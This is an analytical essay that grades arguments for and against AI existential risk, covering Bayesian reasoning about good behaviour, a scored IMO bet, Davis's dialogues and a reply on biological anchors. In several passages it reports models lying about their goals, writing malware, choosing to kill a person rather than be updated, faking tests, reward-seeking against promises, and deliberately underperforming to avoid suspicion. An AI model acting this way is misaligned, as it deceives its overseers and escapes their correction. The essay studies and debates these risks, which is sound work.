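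In Klurl's other illustration, a source of random noise would take longer than the age of the universe to produce the complete works of "Shake-sphere." A generator that uses the frequency of each group of three symbols would be vastly faster but still far too slow. He is right about such generators. But modern language models also learn from the statistics of text, and they can write a coherent play in a minute or so. They are a much stronger filter of the same general kind. A large space of possibilities is no obstacle if the filter is strong enough, as Klurl says about competent builders of space stations.

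His argument about simplicity also changes when the learner has been trained on human writing. He says that korrigibility only feels simple to a machine because many kilobytes of code and data already implement it inside the machine's own mind. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's essay suggested that what matters for AI is a goal's complexity given everything the model has already learned. A language model has already learned what following instructions means, so training may need only to point it to that concept, which helps the optimists' case.

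But a model that has a concept of instructions also has a concept of graders, so training could as easily point it toward reward-seeking as toward the intended aim. Suppose training favors the intended aim a trillion to one over every other rival, but doesn't favor it over reward-seeking. By Klurl's formula, the chance of getting the intended aim is then only about 50%. Klurl therefore needs only one rival that passes every filter, rather than a thousand strange alternatives such as "love," "imitation" and "respect." The story would have been a better answer to real optimists if he had named one.

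### How much good behavior proves

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply to the objection is that an AI which deeply wants to help and an AI with odder drives would both act helpful in the typical case. An AI able to hide its aims would have an additional reason to do so. Good behavior therefore supports the hopeful explanation only to the extent that the other explanation makes it less likely. Bayes' rule expresses this exactly:

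odds afterward = odds before × P(good behavior | safe aims) / P(good behavior | other aims)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that safe aims and other aims are equally probable, and that an AI with safe aims would behave well in 99% of tests. All of these numbers are invented. After one test in which the AI behaves well, the result depends on how often an AI with other aims would have passed it:

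| Chance that an AI with other aims passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safe aims afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% |
| 50% | 2 | 66% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 99% | 1 | 50% |

Barnett and colleagues reason as if the first row were closest to the truth when they say that Yudkowsky's theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone. The Listener's fourth stage belongs in the last row. Neither row is right for every AI. A clumsy system with bad aims would probably give itself away, so good behavior from a clumsy system is reassuring, though the same behavior is much less reassuring from a system that understands its tests.

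Millions of good conversations don't settle the question, because an AI that hides its aims as a matter of policy will hide them in every test. If each test were independent and the ratio were only 1.1, 100 tests would raise the odds about 14,000 times. But if the same policy explains all 100 passes, they provide little more evidence than one.

Barnett and colleagues also discuss a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and a poisoner would bring cookies too, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The formula shows why they are right. If one coworker in a million is a poisoner and the likelihood ratio is 1, the chance of poison after the cookies arrive is still the starting one in a million.

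People have good reason to give coworkers such favorable odds, since they have long experience of human beings. They have no comparable experience of AI systems much more capable than people. So when good behavior is equally likely either way, the dispute returns to how training works and what aims it tends to produce. The Epistemologist says something similar in the 2024 dialogue, that when two theories explain the observations equally well, one has to ask which is more probable on other grounds.

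### Six bad cases and a promise

Yudkowsky and Soares think the edge cases are more informative than typical behavior, and their appendix lists six kinds of worrying behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Nine out of ten models chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario rather than undergo an update, or at least acted out the choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologized when caught, then cheated again. Grok called itself "MechaHitler." ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and several chatbots encouraged users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AIs had alien drives.

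Barnett and colleagues answer that all six behaviors are distinctly human; Hitler, for example, was a person. They also say that such behavior is rare, and that the list therefore supports the view that AIs have human drives. This answer is clever but mostly misses premise 2, which requires only that an AI's aims differ from the intended ones. A reader of their essay remarked that a superintelligent human could also be a disaster, for ordinary selfish reasons. Barnett and colleagues' answer bears more on premise 3, since an AI with drives like ours would be more likely to leave some room for people.

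The delusions are the best of the six cases because they separate knowing what is right from caring about it. ChatGPT can explain that it is wrong to encourage a psychotic person's beliefs, and it has encouraged them anyway. Barnett's 2023 essay established only that models have the knowledge. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the model may lose track of what it knows several hours into a conversation. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* they describe a language model as slipping between personas, and they say the machinery that picks the persona is what matters. They don't show what that machinery aims at, and nobody else has either.

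*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* gives a more hopeful reading of such experiments. One experiment gave a model the chance to trade on inside information. Real trading companies take calculated legal risks, so the model might reasonably have thought that its operators wanted the trade. The rate of insider trading fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged such behavior and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. This suggests that some alarming results come from unclear instructions. But a model that cared only about satisfying whoever was judging it might respond to clear instructions the same way.

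To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a case where the developer wants one thing and the grader rewards another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to create one. The researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They trained in these beliefs rather than stating them in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test.

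Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of o3, the copy that thought the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The two explanations of good behavior therefore make different predictions here, and the results fit pleasing the grader better.

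The experiment shows that ordinary training for ability can produce a model whose honesty depends largely on what it thinks earns a reward. It doesn't show that the models people use behave this way, because these versions of o3 had no safety training. The paper also cites Anthropic's own report on a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." This is a small example of the concealment in the Listener's fourth stage, although the model wrote its reasoning down where people could read it.

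The same paper reports how two versions of o3 did on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of the transcripts, and their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one example, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one. The model satisfied the grader instead of the user. Behavior this common is hard to dismiss as a rare lapse, even on tests designed to elicit it. But it isn't much evidence of a long-term plan against humanity, because a model might please its grader as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, and the researchers' measure doesn't distinguish the two.

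The objection therefore weakens the strong version of premise 2, in which a mature AI's preferences almost certainly won't match ours however people train it. Developers have instilled a great deal of intended behavior, and the analogy with evolution is a poor reason to expect the worst. But the weaker version is enough for the standard argument, and the evidence from 2026 supports it by showing that training can produce a system that does what people want for a reason that might not last.

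Optimists can reply that developers will find such problems and train them away. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, belongs to a series that proposes controlling each generation of AI well enough to use it to help make the next one safe. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported some progress in this direction in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. A model that behaves well only to please its grader gives them no failure to measure until somebody finds a situation in which the grader and the developer disagree.

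## The demand for testable predictions

An AI that hid its aims well would behave just like an AI with good aims until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A theory that expects such an AI can seem to fit anything people observe beforehand, and critics often object that a good theory wouldn't. They may be demanding any of three things:

- Some possible observation would count against the theory.
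- The theory says in advance what AI systems will do in the near future, and its opponents expect something different.
- Nobody takes drastic action, such as banning advanced AI, without direct evidence of the danger.

An astronomer who calculates that a comet will hit Earth in 60 years has a refutable theory, since the comet may miss. She can also offer forecasts, because the same calculation gives the comet's position next month. But if direct evidence means an impact, she can't provide it until it is too late to act.

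If somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and everyone survived, that would refute the standard argument. Nobody who takes the argument seriously wants to run that test, so it is more useful to ask whether the argument implies any predictions that are safer to check.

### What the critics ask for

Barnett and colleagues, whose essay has the word "unfalsifiable" in its title, are mainly asking for forecasts. They say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an existing unfriendly superintelligence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about training seems to yield no testable predictions about earlier systems. They add that the two men didn't foresee language models or predict that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with the evidence.

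The essay isn't quite consistent about this, because it also claims that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely catch them doing. If so, the theory does make a prediction, though one that has done badly. Perhaps the theory is so vague that its critics and authors derive different predictions from it, which would still be a fault. But Barnett and colleagues' alternative, that AIs have human drives, has a similar problem. People have done almost everything at some time, so it is hard to think of any misbehavior that would count against the alternative.

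One reader replied under the essay that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can still give people reason to worry. That is true, and it would explain why the theory offers few early forecasts, but it doesn't justify great confidence in a theory that has passed few tests.

Christiano asked for forecasts too. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he said that his picture of the future seemed to let him answer many more questions than Yudkowsky's did, even if only with probabilities, "rather than bailing with 'the future is hard to predict'." Another participant suggested why someone with a good theory might still decline to answer. It is easy to predict that the number of apples sold will equal the number bought, but much harder to predict their price. Yudkowsky might similarly know where AI development ends without knowing what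 happens on the way. This comparison only partly defends him, because people can't yet check his prediction about the endpoint as they can check the rule about apples.

Other people want to wait for evidence. A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wants to see that the AI baby is dangerous "before we strangle it in the crib." Whether waiting is sensible or reckless depends on whether people will be able to correct the first serious failure, so Tabarrok and Yudkowsky are partly disagreeing about premise 4. But evidence of danger needn't be a catastrophe, and a good deal depends on how much warning Tabarrok would accept.

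### The coin and the cliff

In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, the Spokesperson for the pyramid scheme asks whether the Epistemologist is 100% sure that the next investors won't get their money back in two years. The Epistemologist isn't, because even if Bankman is scheming, he may find enough new investors to last another two years. The Spokesperson calls this unfalsifiable, since if Bankman pays out again, the Epistemologist will only reply that the scheme hasn't collapsed yet and might later. He considers the promise of 144% bold and clear by contrast.

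The Epistemologist first answers with an example. Suppose he thinks a coin is fair, and somebody else thinks it always lands heads. One flip has a 50% chance of refuting the other person's theory, while neither result would refute his own. He says it would be silly to conclude from this that every coin you pick up in the street always lands heads. Being easy to refute is convenient in a belief, he says, but it isn't the only virtue a belief can have, and some true beliefs lack it.

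His other example is a person thinking of running blindly toward the edge of a cliff. The Epistemologist can't predict exactly how fast this person will run, so he can't say whether the runner will be falling or dead after five seconds. The theory "I will fly and never die" makes a definite prediction for the same moment, but that doesn't make it more reasonable.

The coin example shows that a theory isn't more likely to be true just because it is easier to refute. Theories still need testing, and more flips would test the fair-coin theory. If the coin landed heads 20 times in a row, the Epistemologist ought to change his mind, because the chance of that under his theory is about one in a million. Evidence can gradually make a probabilistic theory less likely even if no single observation refutes it.

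The cliff example shows that it is unreasonable to demand an exact date, or to wait for direct evidence when the only direct evidence is the fall. But people who warn others about cliffs can easily make testable forecasts, such as when a stone dropped over the edge will land. The runner should listen to them because the theory of falling has already passed so many tests. Barnett and colleagues want similar tests of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, and neither example gives a reason to exempt it.

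The Epistemologist could have offered such tests for Bankman. If Bankman pays old investors with new investors' money, his payments should stop when deposits stop, and no broker should have records of profitable trades. Nobody in the dialogue asks to see the accounts. One reader rebutted the Spokesperson without using philosophy, by pointing out that people who offer such lucrative deals have usually turned out to be cheats. This argument works well against a pyramid scheme because there have been so many earlier ones, but there are no earlier superintelligences to judge by.

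### The Scientist's better question

The Scientist asks whether expecting the same returns is in some real sense more empirical than expecting a collapse. The Epistemologist asks whether he expects returns of 20% a year until the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, since the returns would surely stop after a nuclear war, and suggests generalizing only within the context in which people made their observations. The Epistemologist says he can use the same rule. Swindlers often win people's trust in one phase and take their money in another, and observations from the first phase needn't apply to the second. People need some theory to decide what counts as the same context.

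The Scientist then suggests relying on theories backed by direct observation, which is close to what Barnett and colleagues want. The Epistemologist replies that the Scientist has just assumed that protons decay, which nobody has ever observed.

This is a good debating point, but proton decay is a poor example because people with a theory about the very distant future found a way to test it in the present. Physicists have spent decades watching large tanks of water for a decaying proton, and their failure to see one has ruled out the simplest theories that predicted it. The Scientist says only that he is less confident about proton decay than about electrons. He then goes back to asking for some acknowledgment that simple extrapolation has merit. The Epistemologist eventually agrees that it is the right way to predict next year's measurement of an electron's mass, where there is no other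 basis for a prediction.

The grade for this dialogue is "weakened." The Spokesperson understands that a theory shouldn't be able to explain every outcome, but he wants certainty about a date. The Scientist understands that a theory needs support from observation, but he never asks what the Epistemologist expects to see before the collapse. Only together do they make most of a real critic's argument. The date rule doesn't change the grade, because Christiano had been asking Yudkowsky for forecasts since 2021. The rocket dialogue keeps its earlier grade, also "weakened," because Alfonso asks Beth for a proof and not a prediction.

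### Trapaucius proposes an experiment

Trapaucius makes a version of all three demands in *On Fleshling Safety*. When Klurl suggests that human children may obey their parents out of some instinct other than korrigibility, Trapaucius accuses him of defending his beliefs "into the realm of unfalsifiability." He complains that an unspecified instinct could fit any observation.

This is a fair complaint, and Klurl doesn't fully answer it. He replies that a thousand other instincts would also make children listen to their parents sometimes. He then points out that Trapaucius can dismiss every disobedient child as an error, so no observation could count against korrigibility either.

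Klurl could have made a prediction instead. He thinks the instinct makes children listen in situations where listening was, on average, an evolutionary advantage. If so, children should disobey more often where their interests differ from their parents', whereas mere errors should show no such pattern. A skeptic who wanted testable predictions would have asked Klurl for the pattern and looked for it. Trapaucius says he doesn't know of any such pattern and drops the subject.

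Earlier in the same debate, Trapaucius says that he will gladly believe Klurl's theories, but only if experiments on the planet prove them. Klurl answers that they have to decide about the shields before they arrive. This is a good reply to the demand to wait, but the shields only use fuel. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would require a vastly greater sacrifice, and people can reasonably ask for more evidence before they accept it.

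Once in orbit, Trapaucius proposes to ask a captured human how to win humanity's obedience. Trapaucius will consider Klurl's theory confirmed if the human advises him to take off his armor, share the controls of his ship and throw himself into a star. If not, he tells Klurl, "you are falsified." Klurl objects that a sensible captive would lie more subtly. An obedient human and a cunning one would both avoid such ridiculous advice, so the test can hardly distinguish between them.

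Trapaucius also explains everything after the fact, as Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky of doing. He predicted that humans couldn't possibly have nuclear weapons. When he learns that they have thousands, he decides that his reasoning had "tremendous margin to spare," because the missiles couldn't have taken his ship by surprise. This is good satire, but the real critics rely on the premise that the worried side has the poor forecasting record. In the story, Klurl's worries keep coming true and the skeptic has to make excuses, so the grade is again "weakened."

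### The arguments next door

A reader posted a long review under the 2024 dialogue, and it is more useful than most complaints about the dialogue. The reviewer thinks the parts that don't discuss AI are great, but objects to the part about the "AI-permitting faction." There, the reviewer says, Yudkowsky refutes a bad argument that some people do make, associates it with AI risk skepticism in general, and doesn't warn readers that better arguments sound much like it. The reviewer lists three of these better arguments, without endorsing all of them.

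The first is about how easy current systems are to steer. If AIs had learned to answer difficult questions much more readily than to respect moral rules, people would rightly have become more worried about future systems. They should therefore become somewhat less worried if steering turns out to be easy, even if current systems are too weak to scheme. The reviewer is unsure what Yudkowsky predicted about this, and thinks he should lose some credit for not being clear.

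The second is the best version of the demand for testable predictions. It should be possible to produce evidence for or against scheming before it is too late. People with views like MIRI's often don't discuss what experiments would show, and don't argue convincingly that useful experiments would be very hard to run. The reviewer calls it a bad sign if they don't try hard to make their view falsifiable before it leads them to call for aggressive action.

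According to the third, conceptual arguments have a bad record, so people should give weight only to the simplest ones, and scheming then looks unlikely. The reviewer partly agrees but says conceptual arguments against scheming deserve the same discount. Based on the simple arguments on both sides, the reviewer puts the chance of scheming at about 25%.

The reviewer also expects experiments to raise or lower the odds by a factor of perhaps three before any catastrophe. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Tripling them gives 1 to 1, or 50%, and dividing them by three gives 1 to 9, or 10%. Neither result would settle the matter, but a government might well act differently at 50% than at 10%.

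Nobody in the dialogue argues that such evidence can be obtained. The Listener claims that once companies train models not to talk about wiping out humanity, nobody can reliably observe what later models would otherwise be thinking. No character asks why researchers couldn't study a model before that training, or build a situation in which honest and scheming models would act differently. Trapaucius believes in experiments, but he chooses poor ones, and his lie detector also fails.

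The reviewer's case looks stronger now than in 2024. The 2026 experiment on o3's beliefs about its grader studied reward-seeking, not scheming, but it could have come out either way, and running it didn't risk a catastrophe.

### Looking for something to bet on

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find forecasts on which they disagreed, but this was surprisingly difficult. Yudkowsky said that, apart from obvious cases, he had trouble finding events to which he gave even a 75% chance. Christiano looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days."

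Yudkowsky named three events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: average programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train an AI model. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model until people had dealt with the risk of misalignment.

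Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of world growth above 10% before 2045. Four years at 10% would make the economy about 46% larger, so this condition is easier to meet than a doubling. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano admitted that paying him only then was unsatisfying.

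They had better luck with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in which contestants attempt six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus also happened to give about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said the chance was at least 16%.

In early 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, and Christiano later treated his forecast for gold as exactly 16%.

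Google DeepMind came close in 2024 with a system that solved four problems and reached the silver standard, although experts had to translate the problems for it and it needed two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a new model had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5 hours that students get. The contest's coordinators gave its answers 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Willison noted in a 2025 blog post of the same title that OpenAI's model had the same score and also failed on problem 6.

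Manifold ran a prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved to yes on 9 December 2025, after Christiano confirmed the result.

### Scoring the bet

A logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the probability *p* that they gave to whatever actually happened:

score = log₂(p)

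A perfect forecast scores 0, and each halving of *p* worsens the score by one point, or bit. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they really believe.

An AI won gold, so *p*, the probability each gave to the actual outcome, is 0.16 for Yudkowsky and 0.08 for Christiano. If no AI had won, the values would have been 0.84 and 0.92.

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Difference |
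|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log₂(0.16) = −2.64 | log₂(0.08) = −3.64 | Yudkowsky ahead by 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | log₂(0.84) = −0.25 | log₂(0.92) = −0.12 | Christiano ahead by 0.13 bits |

Christiano had calculated both differences before the result and put the second at an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won, but both men scored poorly because they thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who put the chance at 30% would have scored −1.74, beating Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

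One bit of evidence means that someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, if this were the only evidence and a fair test of their views. Christiano originally suggested updating that way. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that his version was unreasonable as general advice and moved it to a footnote.

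The bet was unlikely to settle much. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he had a 16% chance of gaining 1 bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits. He would need about 20 independent bets like this to expect to get one bit ahead.

The result also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Five correct answers were just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky might have lost the bet if one of those five had been harder. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up, but it doesn't show that he predicted better than Yudkowsky, because there is no rival forecast to compare it with.

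Christiano had also written that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are big changes for a bet that he called mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

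The bet provides even less evidence about misalignment, because it was about what AI can do. The two men could have agreed on every Olympiad result and still disagreed about the winning system's goals. A much better test of premise 2 would have been a bet on whether an AI without safety training would keep a promise when its grader rewarded breaking it.

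## Invented skeptics modelled on real critics

Trapaucius, Alfonso and the Spokesperson all lack premises that real critics rely on, but writers can invent good skeptics. Simplicia, in Davis's three plays, is much better informed than any of those three characters. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has characters who speak for a real forecaster and a real organization, and one of the organization's leaders wrote a reply.

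### Simplicia's case

In the first play, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023), Doomimir says that humanity has made no progress on alignment. Simplicia shows him GPT-4 agreeing to let its user shut it down. He calls this roleplay, since the same model would claim to be a cat or a rock if someone told it to. She agrees that it is a simulation, but thinks a simulated agent is still an agent. When such a model does useful work, she says, it follows the steps a person would follow. For example, the SayCan system turns "I spilled something; can you help?" into instructions for a robot to find a sponge and bring it over.

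Her favorite evidence is a small network that learned to add on a clock with 59 hours, where 58 plus 3 makes 2. Researchers trained it on 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and it also got the rest right. Each of the roughly 696 sums they held back could have had any of 59 answers. That leaves more than 10^1,200 ways to complete the table, only one of them correct, so someone judging by the count alone would have thought success hopeless.

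In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, she uses this result against the argument that almost none of the goals an AI might have are friendly. Counting the possible goals isn't enough, because training doesn't produce them at random. Doomimir replies that goodness, unlike a sum, has no single right answer. She then offers a messier case, in which two programs that learned English from different texts represent words by lists of numbers that look nothing alike. But if researchers describe each word by its similarity to a shared set of other words, the two sets of descriptions look extremely similar. This is decent evidence that different learners can arrive at the same human concepts, though not that an AI will act on them.

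Doomimir's best reply is about a video game in which an AI learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the AI still ran to the right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have identified that particular failure in advance, because she would have to with a powerful enough system. She has no good answer to this question, which is a small-scale version of premise 4.

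In the third play, *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), Doomimir begins by offering human evolution as empirical evidence. Simplicia prefers a comparison with selective breeding, which has given people loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir answers that breeders who selected the hens that laid most in a shared coop got bullies that made their neighbors lay less. Simplicia says that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure could have expected this. Both are right about the hens, but they disagree about how carefully AI developers will think.

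### The alien actress

Doomimir's most memorable argument compares a language model to a captive alien forced to perform on stage. She can learn her lines and sing and dance as instructed, but the fact that her character is obedient in the script doesn't show whether she plans to rebel after the show. In the second play, Doomimir adds that predicting what nice people say doesn't make you nice, just as predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk.

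The comparison explains well why a polite transcript is weak evidence of good aims, but it explains less well where bad aims would come from. The alien, as Simplicia says, was already an animal with her own goals when her captors found her, whereas a network has no goals before training starts.

One reader of the first play thought Simplicia should have gone further. In the comparison, GPT-4 contains a little agent with its own goals, but the reader saw no evidence that this agent existed or that it had grown between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Training a model to predict text doesn't require one. The reader also thought Simplicia shouldn't have conceded that a superintelligence would eventually behave as if it were maximizing something. Another reader worried that a model with a hidden agent might score better, for instance by breaking into the computer it runs on to find the text it is supposed to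 predict.

The best answer to Simplicia is in the third play, when Doomimir remarks that companies take their text predictor and immediately train it with reinforcement learning. She replies that a little of this doesn't seem dangerous if most of the model's abilities come from copying human reasoning, and that she would worry more if they came directly from reinforcement learning. That was a reasonable position on GPT-4, but developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more. In the 2026 experiment, o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed wishes as that training went on. Reinforcement learning may give a model goals that it didn't have as a text predictor.

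### Simplicia's grades

| Objection | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is continuous | Weakened | She trusts engineers to find and fix faults, but gives no reason to expect steady progress or repairs that last. |
| AI cognition is messy | Weakened | She denies that language models are planners, but doesn't argue that much more capable systems could do without planning. |
| Language models behave well | Full strength | She says that people choose the training data, that models learn human ways of doing things, and that larger systems use the same technology. |
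| The theory should make predictions | Full strength | She asks what Doomimir's theory implies about the behavior of existing systems. |

Barnett could probably accept her speeches about language models as his own. Pope might object to her accepting the comparison between evolution and training, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that point.

Simplicia asks whether the actress comparison shouldn't imply something testable about how models behave in new situations. Doomimir replies that it needn't imply anything people could test without being killed. He gives the example of a con man who borrows $5 and may return it only because he hopes to borrow more. This is a good reason not to trust the con man, but Doomimir then says that he never accused GPT-4 of deceiving anyone. Simplicia asks why, then, he compared it to an actress. Christiano and Barnett have pressed Yudkowsky in much the same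 way.

Davis shares at least some of Simplicia's doubts. In a review of his own third play, he wrote that he started the series to explore his doubts about the usual case for pessimism. He gave Simplicia, the less pessimistic character, the "designated idiot" name to show that he wasn't staking his reputation on heresy. He said that she represents his own views in *The Standard Analogy*.

The character doesn't clearly represent anyone's views but Davis's. According to a reviewer of the second play, Davis has said that the character isn't supposed to pass an ideological Turing test for anyone in particular. The reviewer described her as Davis in a Russian hat and couldn't name a public figure who carefully argues her position. Another reader asked whether any real person thinks a plausible chance that the problem is forgiving is enough to justify going ahead with AGI.

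### An underpowered Doomimir

If Davis shares Simplicia's doubts, the plays are most likely to be unfair to Doomimir, and several readers thought they were. One complained that Doomimir laughs, gloats and loses his temper but never explains why reinforcement learning becomes more dangerous when an AI understands its own situation. Another, who shares much of Doomimir's outlook, praised the third play but thought it was a bit unfair to him.

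Davis admitted a similar difficulty in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. He had asked how likely it is that a model will learn to exploit the people who rate its answers. When he tried to imagine Doomimir's reply, he could think only of a metaphor about inventors of perpetual-motion machines.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, then took over the part, and Davis answered as Simplicia. Wentworth cited an experiment, which was better support than a metaphor. People had judged a robot's attempts to grasp a ball, and the robot had learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A system can therefore find its raters' mistakes without being superintelligent.

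Davis replied that the robot had learned everything by reinforcement, whereas a language model starts from human text and developers can penalize it for straying too far. He cited an experiment in which a model wrote summaries. As researchers relaxed the penalty, people liked the summaries more at first, then less and less as the model filled them with triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp." He also asked why GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe its raters, since it was evidently smart enough to think of it.

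Wentworth answered with a story from a Boy Scout leadership workshop, where each Scout had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembered it, only two Scouts succeeded. One paid his partner a dollar, and the other, Wentworth himself, made his partner think the exercise was over. Deception works better than a threat nobody believes, and successful deception is hard to notice. Developers may therefore think their cycle of testing and repair is working when it has already failed.

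This is a much better reply to the continuity objection than any Doomimir gives on his own, and it doesn't depend on a superintelligence or an alien. Davis had clearly tried to be fair to the pessimists and borrowed many of their analogies, but he still needed a real pessimist to supply this argument.

### Moravec, Open Philanthropy and Humbali

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is about a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the world, using several comparisons with biology, including one with the human brain and one with all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. Then she estimated when somebody could afford that much. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and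 almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's character Eliezer thinks the method is useless. He says the first AGI will use computation so differently from a brain that we can learn nothing from comparing them. He argues that although the brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

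The character called OpenPhil argues back fairly well. When Eliezer says both that Cotra's estimate sets no upper limit on the date and that it is predictably too late, OpenPhil tells him to pick one. Eliezer admits that there is "some justice to that, now that I've come to write out this part" and revises his position. Earlier in the same conversation, OpenPhil claims that its model fits the past very well, and Eliezer asks how. Yudkowsky doesn't write an answer, only a note that Eliezer can't predict what OpenPhil will say. Leaving the answer out is more honest than inventing a weak one, but Eliezer then says he isn't convinced.

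Humbali argues that Eliezer might be wrong, that this doubt should make Eliezer's forecast more spread out, and that Eliezer should therefore move toward Open Philanthropy's later date. Eliezer asks about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It is extremely spread out, but it implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which even Humbali calls overconfident. This is a good refutation, because doubt about a forecast doesn't by itself determine which way to move it.

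At the end of the dialogue, OpenPhil asks whether Eliezer is claiming that they argue like Humbali. Eliezer replies, "Good heavens, no!", but says he recently met one person who did. Humbali is therefore a weak man, a skeptic whose bad arguments have a real proponent but don't represent the other critics. The author acknowledges this, which is unusual.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed both Cotra's report and his organization's attitude to it:

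| What the dialogue implies | Karnofsky's correction |
|---|---|
| The forecast assumes that AGI will come from today's deep learning. | Cotra considered other routes, and her estimate doesn't depend on which one people take. |
| Open Philanthropy thinks Moravec made an obvious blunder. | He thinks Moravec's forecast was impressively good for its time. |
| The method lands on thirty years, just as Platt's law predicts. | His own median was forty years away, and several people who used the report had medians of fifteen or less. |
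| Open Philanthropy presented the report as a grand, authoritative document. | It was a draft for comment, in several Google documents. |

He also agreed that AI development might change dramatically, and that people could reasonably reject the figure for evolution as a central estimate. He thought a milder suspicion of forecasts that always land a few decades away would have been fair. He told people with other reasons to expect AGI soon that Cotra's report gave them no reason to change their minds, which is the opposite of Humbali's advice.

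The OpenPhil character never makes Karnofsky's main argument. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had said that the method was useful for setting limits on the date. If people can eventually afford one expensive route that works, somebody will probably take it or find a cheaper one sooner. This argument depends on the expensive route working. Karnofsky defends that premise. He thinks something not too far from GPT, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender. OpenPhil asks whether the calculation provides a "soft upper bound," but doesn't defend the premise when Eliezer doubts that a scaled-up GPT would ever reach human level. By the standard used for the other dialogues, the character's version is "weakened."

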